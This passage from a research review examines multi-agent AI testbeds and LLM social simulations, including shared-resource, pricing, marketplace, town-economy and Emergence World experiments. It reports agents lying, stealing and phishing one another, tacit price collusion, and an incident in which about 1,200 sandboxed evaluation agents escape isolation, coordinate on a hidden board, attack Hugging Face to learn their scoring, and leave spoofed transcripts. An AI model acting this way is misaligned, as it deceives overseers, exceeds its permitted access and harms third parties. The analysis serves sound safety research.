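The difficulties therefore seem to differ from those of the older fields mostly in degree, though the degree is large. Models' ability to recognise a test comes closest to a difference in kind, since the atmosphere does not change its behaviour in response to being studied. Even this has a precedent in experiments on people, who often behave differently when they know they are being watched.

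### What a testbed should offer

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners, including Google DeepMind, invited proposals for research on the safety of interacting agents that belong to different owners. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the terms, which include grants of up to $1 million per project. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that manages the call, describes the lack of realistic, reproducible environments as the "first major bottleneck" because it makes progress elsewhere hard to evaluate. The foundation wants testbeds, which are controlled settings where researchers can test a question repeatedly while varying the conditions. Its examples include virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations.

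The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* lists five requirements:

- **Scale:** The testbed should hold a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- **Fidelity:** It should capture how the most advanced agents behave, without reducing them to coarse abstractions.
- **External validity:** Researchers should be able to state in which real conditions people should trust its results, and in which they shouldn't.
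- **Safety:** Researchers should be able to study dangerous collective behaviour without letting it escape.
- **Reproducibility:** Different teams should be able to compare their methods.

A test can meet one requirement and fail another. The National Research Council notes that a model can describe a process in great detail and still predict it badly. A market full of the most advanced agents would have high fidelity in the foundation's sense, but it might lack courts, trade unions and other things that affect wages outside the testbed.

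A result can also be reproducible but wrong. Taillandier and colleagues describe how simulated people assigned different personalities may drift towards the language model's default opinions. Every run would then end in much the same consensus, so repeating the experiment would not expose the error.

Scale and fidelity are hard to achieve together, mainly because of cost. Suppose the economists let an advanced language model make every decision for 1,000 firms, with ten decisions per firm on each of 250 working days. One simulated year takes 2.5 million calls to the model, which cost $25,000 at one cent each. Because chance affects the outcome, they might want 30 runs for each of four policies. That would cost $3 million, three times the largest grant in the call, and would cover only one of the ten years they care about. The number of pairs of firms that could interact also grows much faster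 than the number of firms, from 45 pairs among ten firms to 499,500 among 1,000.

Researchers can reduce computing costs by calling the model less often or using simpler agents, but Taillandier and colleagues warn that these changes may affect how agents adapt and how much they differ from one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using distilled models, small models trained to imitate a larger one. However, a distilled model might match the original in 99% of decisions but differ in the rare ones that start a price war.

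Whether such differences matter depends on how they spread through the population. Taillandier and colleagues propose, but have not carried out, a way to measure this. Researchers would introduce an error of size $\epsilon$ into the agents, for instance by corrupting a fraction $\epsilon$ of their memories. They would run the simulation with and without the error, using the same random numbers, and measure the gap $E$ between the two aggregate outcomes at a fixed time. Repeating this for several sizes of error gives an estimate of $\alpha$ in

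$$E \propto \epsilon^{\alpha}.$$

Doubling the error doubles the gap if $\alpha$ is 1 and quadruples it if $\alpha$ is 2. The economists could also run 50 firms with the original model and 50 with the distilled one and compare wages. If the results agreed, they would have some reason to trust the distilled model in a market of that size, but an error that spreads from firm to firm might appear only with 1,000 firms.

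## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers who study how AI agents will trade with one another can experiment on the same models that companies will use in the market, with much the same instructions. Unlike economists who simulate wages with artificial workers, they don't have the difficult task of showing that their agents behave like people. This removes one large doubt about external validity, but others remain about conditions such as the rules, the customers and the length of the experiment.

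### Testbeds and sandbox economies

Researchers often call a closed test environment a sandbox. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly. Its "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and the paper discusses it mainly as a way to organise real business. In one scenario, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that only agents use. The assistant that gave way can later spend this currency on a request that matters more to its owner.

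The permeability of a sandbox economy is how much it and the outside world can affect each other. If people can freely exchange the agents' currency for dollars, a crash in the agents' market will cost them real money. A strict barrier would contain the crash, but it would also stop the agents from booking real rooms. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider a fully impermeable sandbox useless and look for partial barriers, such as a separate currency with human oversight of the exchange. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that many attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could intervene.

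They also distinguish designed economies from those that emerge as more firms adopt agents. By default they expect an emergent, highly permeable economy, meaning that AI agents would take part in the existing economy. No single actor controls permeability, since it results from many people's choices. A company that kept its own agents out of the wider economy might lose business to companies that didn't, so building a barrier is a collective action problem.

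A research testbed resembles a sandbox economy that is both intentional and sealed, and Tomašev and colleagues include economies built for safe experimentation in their scheme. But a sandbox economy succeeds if its agents do useful work and their crises stay inside, while a testbed can succeed even if every trade in it is worthless, as long as researchers learn something true about markets outside it. In a sealed testbed, researchers control every influence on the agents and can repeat a run exactly, apart from the models' own randomness, but they miss anything that would have come from outside. Making the testbed more permeable, by opening it to real news or real customers, restores some of these outside influences but makes the results harder to explain.

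### Shared resources and prices

Early experiments with language models put small groups of agents in closed simulations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Each simulated month, they decide how much to take and discuss what to do next. Nearly all the models tested used up the resource, and even the best one sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did worse when they couldn't talk, and better when the agents had to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

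Developers have since replaced those models, so the survival rates are out of date. But GovSim does show that agents can ruin a shared resource even if nobody has trained them to be greedy. Piatti and colleagues traced many of the failures to the models not working out how their catches would later affect the group. A tester could look for that weakness in a single model, as Tilli recommends. But better foresight alone would not save the lake in the fishery example.

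In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, set prices for competing firms over many rounds. Unlike the sellers in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, these agents could not message one another and saw only past prices and results. Although nobody told them to collude, prices quickly settled above the competitive level. How far above depended heavily on apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions. Prices seem to have stayed high partly because the agents avoided cuts that could start a price war.

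Competition law mainly forbids agreements between firms, and these agents made none. It therefore matters to regulators that such prices are possible without an agreement, and a sealed experiment can establish that. The experiment cannot show how much more shoppers would pay in a real market. Its simulated customers follow a formula, no new firm can enter and undercut the others, and predicting real prices would require knowing what instructions real firms give their agents.

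### A marketplace with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a more complete market, in which assistants shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and agua fresca and has free parking. The assistant searches the marketplace, questions several businesses, receives proposals and pays for one of them. At the start it doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget. The researchers invented all the customers and all the businesses (Mexican restaurants and building contractors), so they could measure how much each customer gained and compare the total with the best achievable.

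The most advanced models came close to the best achievable total, but only under ideal search conditions. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, and Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as higher quality.

A tester could find part of this bias in a single assistant by showing it the same two offers in both orders and counting how often it picks the earlier one. With the marketplace, researchers can also estimate how much speed is worth to a business and test remedies, such as having the operator hold back all proposals for a minute and then show them in random order.

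Over time, businesses would presumably respond to the bias by spending more on faster replies and less on better food. Tomašev and colleagues foresee a similar race, which they call high-frequency negotiation, in which agents bargain faster and faster to get better deals for their owners. A simulated market with a fixed set of businesses cannot show whether such a race would happen. Testing that would require a replacement rule like those used in selection experiments, and the experimenter would have to decide how quickly slow businesses fail.

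### A town economy in which money stopped moving

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) followed money through a larger population in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* They put 100 agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 registered businesses. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The simulation accounts for every rupee. Tourists bring money in, a government account takes some out, and agents and businesses hold the rest.

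The researchers compared a quiet town, where a tourist arrives every two hours on average, with a busy one, where six arrive every hour. They ran each for two simulated weeks, with eight or nine runs per version. The amounts in the table are averages in Nepalese rupees.

| | Quiet town | Busy town | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by tourists | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Revenue of all businesses | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
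| Businesses that sold anything | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Revenue rose about 4.6-fold because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about 3.07 times as much on average ($1.50 \times 3.07 \approx 4.6$). But wages hardly changed, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. The residents didn't buy more either. If all the tourists' money went to businesses, subtracting it from revenue leaves about 202,000 rupees of other sales in the quiet town and 203,000 in the busy one.

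The money stayed with the businesses because their owners could pass it on but rarely did. In a typical run, only about 18 of the agents' roughly 28,000 tool calls changed a price. They repriced roughly 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items, whether business was slow or booming. The simulation doesn't raise pay automatically when revenue rises, so wages stayed the same unless an owner thought to change them.

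Residents also spent little of the money that did reach them. In a separate set of runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents. Almost thirteen simulated days later, these agents still had 96.7% of it. Two estimates of the share they spent were 3% and 4%, compared with 20 to 50% in studies of human households.

Hoarding the money would be an error in the simulation if the agents were meant to stand for people, but if they stand for AI agents, it is a finding about how one particular model behaves when it has money and few instructions for using it. Regmi and colleagues lean towards the second reading because they want to know what happens when people deploy agents in economic roles, but they also call the failure the first thing to fix in a plausible model of a human economy. Most companies would deploy an agent to spend money for an owner who wants something,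 and the owner's wishes might keep the money circulating.

Tourism caused the fall in the wage share, and no machine replaced anybody. The fall is therefore not evidence for the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which income no longer reaches workers, though the two look somewhat alike. The researchers also acknowledge that the menus were sticky by design, and they have not separated this from the agents' neglect of a tool they could have used. They propose a simple check, reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but did not carry it out. If adding that one sentence to the instructions got wages moving, their earlier failure to move would be better evidence about the instructions than about economies of AI agents.

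The choice of model mattered a great deal. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers also ran the town with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and compared nine of those runs with Qwen runs that had the same starting conditions. Median wealth was 23% lower, and the share of agents that moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another was 62% higher. If the change of model made no difference, each of the nine pairs would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of all nine differing the same way would be

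$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 \approx 0.004.$$

Every outcome they compared reached that figure, the strongest result possible with nine pairs. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six pairs, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

The length of the run also changed the conclusion. After two weeks, the agents' final ranking by wealth was almost the same as their initial ranking, with a correlation of 0.964. The correlation was 0.832 in four twelve-week runs and 0.752 in a single 26-week run. A study that stopped after two weeks, as many do, would have reported a fixed class structure, even though the ranking was slowly changing. Longer runs cost more money, however. Regmi and colleagues had planned 30 runs for each main condition and ended up with nine, partly because they chose to make the runs longer.

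### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents, has made the most ambitious claims about whole societies. Its paper on *Emergence World* describes towns of ten agents with jobs such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator. The agents can visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, and they see New York's real weather and news. They must earn credits to maintain their energy, and they die if it runs out. Any agent at the town hall can propose a new rule or a punishment, which takes effect if 70% of voters approve. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools for all three.

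The company ran five such towns for 15 days in spring 2026. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The crime counts in the table come from the company's own web report on *Emergence World*.

| Model running the agents | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 |
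| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| All four | 3 | 352 |

The towns started out identical but became strikingly different. According to the paper, the company ran each version several times, and each town's general character stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied. But the paper doesn't give the number of runs, and it reports one "representative" run per town.

One run of each town tells us little about which models are prone to collapse. If the model made no difference and every town had an even chance of dying out, the probability that exactly two of the four single-model towns would die out would be 6/16, or 38%. If the company had run each of the four towns three times and each had always ended the same way, the probability of such consistency under the same assumptions would be only 1 in 256. The repeated runs may well contain this stronger evidence, but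 readers would need to see them.

The paper's best-known claim, based on the mixed town, is that agents take on the norms of those around them, so that safety is a property of the population as well as of the model. The web report says more dramatically that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The paper's figures for explicit violations provide little evidence for this, since the two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The Grok agents changed more, from violations in 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may explain the drop, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the Grok town survived for only about four days, so the two rates also cover different periods. The counts are not entirely settled, since the paper finds 237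 violations in the mixed town and the web report has 352 crimes.

The Claude town also shows how hard it is to measure whether a society is good. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. The paper calls the town stable and deliberative, but on its own scale, approval above 85% suggests a rubber stamp. The same town had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, agents begged others for credits, saying they had run out, when the records showed they still had some. Lies were also difficult to count. An AI classifier flagged 28 statements in the mixed town as deceptive, but the researchers could confirm only 12 against the records, partly because the classifier had flagged truthful reports of thefts and arson.

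A follow-up, Emergence World 2, began on 29 June 2026, and the company released its results in September. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot*, a detailed Hungarian news article, reports that there were now eight towns of ten agents, seven with a single model and one mixed, and that the models were newer, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Barkley (2026), in the Bloomberg report *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, says the experiment lasted 16 days and counts seven towns, perhaps leaving out the mixed one.

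This time the researchers staged three shocks. On the fourth day, they sent the agents phishing messages. On the tenth, they sent a false notice that human legislators were about to shut the town down. On the thirteenth, they gave the agents a search tool that exposed their private diaries, and told them it came from a break-in. In the Gemini town, one agent recognized the phishing attack within minutes and warned the others, but later used the attacker's style to get money out of them. In the DeepSeek town, agents found out in under three hours that no shutdown law existed. Over the next five days, agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, including 56 times by the agent that had published the correction.

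A test of one agent could reveal that it fails to act on its own correction, but not how a false rumour outlasts a published correction in a group. The DeepSeek case is a useful demonstration that this can happen. It doesn't show how often, because neither Qubit nor Barkley mentions any repeated runs or a comparison town without the shocks. Ten agents in one town also don't amount to ten independent observations. When the diaries became searchable, one agent in the Gemini town ran 140 of the town's 185 searches. With a slightly different history, the agents there might have seemed almost uninterested in each other's diaries.

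One result did recur. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*, a Greek news report, says that the Grok town collapsed on the fourth day, about when the earlier Grok town had died out. The newer town used a later version of Grok, so the similar timing hints at something that persists across Grok versions. But the phishing also began on the fourth day and may have caused the collapse instead.

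Emergence AI has a commercial interest in how people read these experiments. Its web report concludes that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that formally verified safety systems must become a foundation of autonomous AI. Qubit points out that the company sells services to businesses based on the same idea, that safeguards should be built around the agent. The results may still be right, and the company has released prompts and logs that others can check. But its commercial interest is a reason to give the logs more weight than the company's headlines, at least until an independent group has repeated the experiment.

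### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Some researchers give agents tasks in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy, realistic task that researchers run once or a few times and study by reading the agent's logs closely. In their first example, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were stored. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Development cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, nearly all of which went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

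That experiment had one agent, but it is relevant to a population-level outcome. At $25 per app, a million dollars would pay for developing 40,000 apps, and Kapoor and colleagues warn app stores to prepare for a flood of spam. The evaluation gives the cost and shows that an agent can get an app through review. Predicting whether such apps would overwhelm the review system would also require knowing how many people would want to submit them and how quickly Apple would change its rules.

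Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in evidence from open-world evaluations. Chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between models, so a few runs are not enough to rank the models. A success under favourable conditions may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. And because the internet changes, repeating the same task a year later would be a different test. Some open-world evaluations involve groups, such as AI Village, in which agents pursue open-ended goals together. The Indian science magazine Shaastra reports that AI Village has run for 435 days, four hours at a time, far longer than the experiments in simulated towns.

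The most important evidence from outside the laboratory came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to share an unapproved message board.

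noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by an Italian technology firm, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 per agent, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. As the investigators reconstruct it, the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation would score them. Their sandboxes were meant to be impermeable, in the terms of Tomašev and colleagues, and turned out not to be.

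The incident is stronger evidence about populations than any of the simulated towns in one respect, because it happened in a real deployment of advanced agents. There is therefore no gap between the test and the target system, at least for evaluations of this kind. Nobody had designed the board or instructed the agents to work together, whereas Emergence World gave its agents a town hall and a voting rule. The incident shows that a large group of agents can begin to coordinate while their developer believes they are separate.

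The incident is still one event without a comparison group, so researchers can't tell from it whether 100 agents, or agents with a different goal or model, would have done the same. The agents also shared a developer and a task, so the incident is weak evidence of how agents whose owners compete would behave. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so researchers also need to check the records. Sociologists and economists sometimes deal with falsified records, but researchers who experiment with AI agents have generally treated their logs as complete and accurate.

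The incident also undermines the assumption in single-model evaluations that runs are independent. A tester who runs the same task 1,200 times normally treats the results as 1,200 separate observations of one model. If the agents share what they learn, one discovery can raise many scores at once, and the average no longer shows what an agent would do alone. The evaluators in this incident set out to test individual agents and did not know that the agents were interacting.

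### Why results about markets carry over better than results about societies

A real marketplace for AI agents would itself be software, so researchers can build a testbed that copies almost exactly the operator's rules for how search works, who may send messages and when a payment goes through. They can also use the same models as agents. Some modest claims about markets are therefore likely to hold outside the laboratory: sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, a quick offer can beat a better one, and a poor search system can eliminate much of the benefit customers would get from good agents.

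The sizes of these effects are much less certain. GPT-4's prices and the 10-to-30-fold speed advantage are specific to the models tested, and the town economy changed in every measured respect when the researchers replaced one model with another. Researchers who want current figures have to repeat the experiments with each new generation of models. The results also depend on the agents' instructions. Experimenters who don't know what instructions firms will give can try many versions and report the range of results.

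Claims about societies are harder to support, because the simulated towns have only rudimentary institutions. When a proposal passes in Emergence World, the software carries it out. Nobody has to collect a tax or persuade the police to enforce an unpopular rule, and no court can strike the rule down. In Pokhara's simulated economy, the government is little more than an account that money flows into and out of. The agents have no elected officials to lobby, and the researchers list the lack of governance among the study's limitations. Experiments like these can show how ten agents vote, but votes without opposition, budgets or enforcement are weak evidence about whether AI agents could sustain a democracy.

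The designers' rules can also produce results that look like laws of society. Emergence AI claims in a web report that agent societies hit tipping points, where coordination either takes hold or collapses, rather than declining gradually. The collapses may be partly due to the rule that agents die when their energy runs out. Each death leaves fewer agents to help the others or vote for a rescue, which makes a sudden collapse more likely. In the Pokhara town economy, where agents keep going without money, the wealth ranking changed slowly over many weeks. The different survival rules may be enough to explain why the two simulations suggest opposite conclusions about how societies change. Researchers could test this by running Emergence World with permanent survival, or by letting poor agents die in Pokhara.

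Gradual disempowerment is hard to study in these experiments for a more basic reason. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government will neglect its citizens once it no longer depends on their work and taxes. None of the simulated towns has human residents who could lose influence, or a government that depends on anyone. Longer runs or better models would not change this. An experiment on how people lose influence has to include people or a credible substitute for them.

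## Language models as stand-ins for human populations

Researchers can't automate a country's work for twenty years to test whether its government stops listening to voters, so some use language models to simulate the people. Unlike in the market experiments, the main question is then whether the agents behave like humans.

### How a language model plays a person

Suppose researchers want to know how people in a factory town would react as machines took over their jobs. They can simulate the town with a language model by writing a profile for each resident, such as "Maria, 55, packs boxes in a warehouse and left school at 16". They can draw the details from a census so that the simulated town has a realistic mix of ages and jobs. Each time Maria has to act, the model receives her profile and an instruction to behave as she would.

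The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so a separate program stores Maria's experiences as short notes. Before each decision, the program adds the notes that seem most relevant, recent or important to the prompt, and the model writes Maria's next action or message. The simulation then updates the town, passes on any message, and starts the next round. Sometimes the model also condenses the notes into a broader conclusion, such as "my employer never warns us about layoffs". Taillandier and colleagues find this combination of memory, reflection, planning and communication in many current systems.

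An influential early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), placed 25 agents in a small virtual town. To evaluate them, 100 people compared interview answers from four versions of the agents with answers written by a person. This tested whether the agents were believable, not whether they were accurate. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) point out that an agent can stay in character and still reach its decisions by the wrong process. For example, an agent playing a worker might explain convincingly why she won't join a strike that most people like her would join.

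Researchers have since applied the method to policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) mentions a study of universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents and another of vaccine hesitancy. In the vaccine study, the agents' profiles came from census data, but some agents acted in ways that were inconsistent with their profiles.

### How accurately models predict individuals

The case for using language models to simulate people began with surveys. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the demographic profiles of thousands of real survey respondents and compared its answers with theirs. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reproduced many of the relationships between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes.

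Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated particular people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The participants took a set of surveys and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. On a long-running US social survey, the agents scored 85%, which is the rate at which they matched participants' answers divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own (*Identity from the Outside*, 2026). For example, if a participant repeats 80% of her answers and her agent matches 68%, the agent scores 85%. Agents given only a person's demographics scored about 70%.

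A newer dataset, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans who answered hundreds of questions on personality, reasoning and economic choices. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that agents built from it predict 71.7% of answers correctly on average, or about 88% of the human benchmark. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. That weakness matters for the factory town because the researchers there want to know how people respond to a change.

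High accuracy scores can also be less impressive than they look. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), agents with detailed information about a person scored 0.748 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but random answers scored 0.629 and agents with only demographic information scored 0.746. The difference of 0.002 between the two kinds of agent could easily be chance. This seems to conflict with the 15 points that interviews added in the study by Park and colleagues, but personal details may help much less with unfamiliar questions than with questions close to those a person has already discussed. A highly automated economy would raise many unfamiliar questions.

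In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the method but accept that it has five problems. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) summarises these problems: simulated people vary too little, have systematic biases, try to please the user, can give accurate-looking answers that don't reflect the underlying social process, and may not generalise to new settings. Anthis and colleagues consider all five tractable and suggest, for example, reducing the influence of the training that teaches models to follow instructions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites supporting evidence that, across several families of models, the training after the initial learning from text made models behave less like humans.

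For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious use in exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive. In the factory town, a simulation might suggest that residents care more about losing their shift partners than about losing pay. The researchers could then ask real workers about it.

### The PIMMUR audit

Many researchers claim more than that for their published simulations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026, revised in September) audits 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It checks them against six principles that a simulation of human society should follow, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The table gives the share of studies that met each principle, leaving out studies that didn't report enough to tell.

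| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, directly or through a shared environment | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
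| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about real people | 36.1% |

Of the studies, 91.1% broke at least one principle, and only 14 (2.4%) clearly met all six. The auditors regard the rates in the table as upper limits, because researchers who leave out details of their method probably didn't follow the relevant principle. A study that breaks a principle may still have a correct result, but the result could have another explanation.

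To test unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to identify the experiment and its expected outcome. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall, with a rate of about 91% for experiments on public goods and shared resources, such as the fishery, and 25% for open-ended societies. A model that recognises a famous experiment was probably trained on accounts of how people behaved in it, so if its agents behave the same way, they may only be reproducing those accounts.

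In an earlier pilot, the auditors found a recognition rate of 50.8% with models of the GPT-4o generation. They attribute the rise since then to newer models knowing more and being better at working out what an experiment is for. If so, better models will make the problem worse. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, which the auditors found through a different database and selected partly because they compared simulations with human behaviour, so some of the rise could come from the change of sample. Giving the old and new models the same instructions would show how much of the rise the change of sample explains.

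The result for minimal control is less firm. On average, the six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as constraining the outcome, but individual models ranged from 27% to 72%. The auditors compared these labels with human judgements of 33 simulations. Agreement averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The models often misclassified ordinary personality descriptions as steering, so the true share may be lower than half.

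The auditors also repeated five published experiments with the flaws removed. In the first, agents spread fake news after being told to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news at the end fell from 56% to 33%.

The second tested the theory that groups of three settle into stable patterns of friendship and hostility, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original agents received a list of who liked whom, which revealed the theory being tested. When agents had to infer these relationships from conversation instead, the share of stable patterns fell from 61% to 34%. The agents often befriended two others who were enemies and stayed friends with both.

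In the third experiment, 15 agents passed a message along a chain with instructions to repeat it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message changed faster, and the auditors found no statistically significant difference between these chains and chains told to be inaccurate.

The fourth experiment tested whether agents follow the majority. In the original, an agent read how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, it had to learn the others' views through discussion, and it followed the majority less often. This comparison is harder to interpret because a discussion is also a weaker signal of what the majority thinks, so people might conform less in that setting too.

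The fifth result, that agents joining a social network produce a few members with very many friends, held even when newcomers chose friends by talking to them instead of seeing how popular they were.

The paper concludes that reported effects often vanish or reverse when researchers follow the principles. Its results are more mixed, since a third of agents still believed the fake news. The auditors chose five experiments that broke at least one of two principles and had complete code, so these can't be used to estimate what share of all 576 results would fail. They do show that a single sentence in a prompt can produce much of what looks like social behaviour.

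### Why accurate individuals can make an inaccurate group

Even agents that predict individuals fairly well can get a group's behavior badly wrong. Suppose 100 workers in the factory town are deciding whether to strike against automation. One will strike alone, another will join once one person is striking, a third once two are, and so on up to 99. The first worker's strike brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 have joined. Now suppose a language model simulates every worker with roughly the average threshold, so that each waits for 50 others. In the simulation nobody strikes, even though it represents the average worker correctly.

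Language models tend to produce too little variety. Their training rewards common responses over rare ones, and Wu and colleagues call the result an "average persona". In one experiment they discuss, players had to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers, such as 33 and 50, but gave far fewer of the answers in between. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 influential simulation papers, 14 of which compared their agents with some form of real-world evidence. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variation, and seven of those nine found too little.

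The same problem affects surveys. Wu and colleagues report that in 2024, Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those from a major US election survey. The averages were close, but ChatGPT's answers varied too little, and statistical analyses of them sometimes led to the opposite conclusions from analyses of the real answers.

Variety matters less for some questions. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation produces divided neighbourhoods even when everyone has the same mild preference for similar neighbours. Researchers therefore need to know whether the outcome they are studying depends on unusual people, as the strike does.

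Agents that run on the same model also share its errors. Suppose the researchers ask 1,000 agents to rate their support for a tax on robots from 0 to 100, and each rating typically misses the real person's by $\sigma = 10$ points. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the typical error in the average rating of $n$ agents is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), the average is off by about 0.3 points. A correlation of 0.2 raises the error to about 4.5 points, and increasing the number of agents to a million would not noticeably reduce it.

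Developers train models to be polite and safe, and Taillandier and colleagues warn that agents trained this way often avoid partisan conflict and drift towards agreement. A simulation of gradual disempowerment whose agents share this tendency might therefore show the public accepting a loss of influence that real people would fight.

Errors can also build up from round to round. If each agent has a 2% chance per round of permanently slipping out of character, about 36% will still be in character after 50 rounds ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). The agents' messages also enter other agents' memories, where the program may summarise them and then summarise the summaries. Taillandier and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the drift towards the model's default opinions, but they haven't measured this effect. They propose tracking $1 - \mathrm{Var}(X_t)/\mathrm{Var}(X_0)$, which rises towards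 1 as the agents' opinions at time $t$, $X_t$, become more alike. Real people also persuade one another, so researchers would need human data to judge how much convergence is unrealistic.

### Too detailed and too artificial

A different objection would apply even if all these errors disappeared. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue that language-model agents are too detailed to serve as an abstraction and too artificial to serve as an explanation. They start from the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread. If $F(t)$ is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it next is

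$$f(t) = [p + qF(t)]\,[1 - F(t)],$$

where $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ the influence of people who have already adopted it. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.15$, adoption begins at 1% of the population a year and reaches 4.25% when half the people have the product. Doubling $q$ raises the second figure to 8%. The model is crude, but anyone can see what imitation does in it.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model agents who talk about the product. A conversation takes minutes, while a step in the model usually represents a year, so one conversation has to stand for a year of changing opinions. The agents may drift to other subjects, such as the weather, so the researchers restrict the topic and length. They could tell the agents to weigh the price and the number of friends who have the product, but a simple rule could do that without any conversation.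 The agents also have to stay in character while changing their minds believably over decades. The simulation produces thousands of pages of dialogue and an adoption curve, but has no parameter $q$ to adjust.

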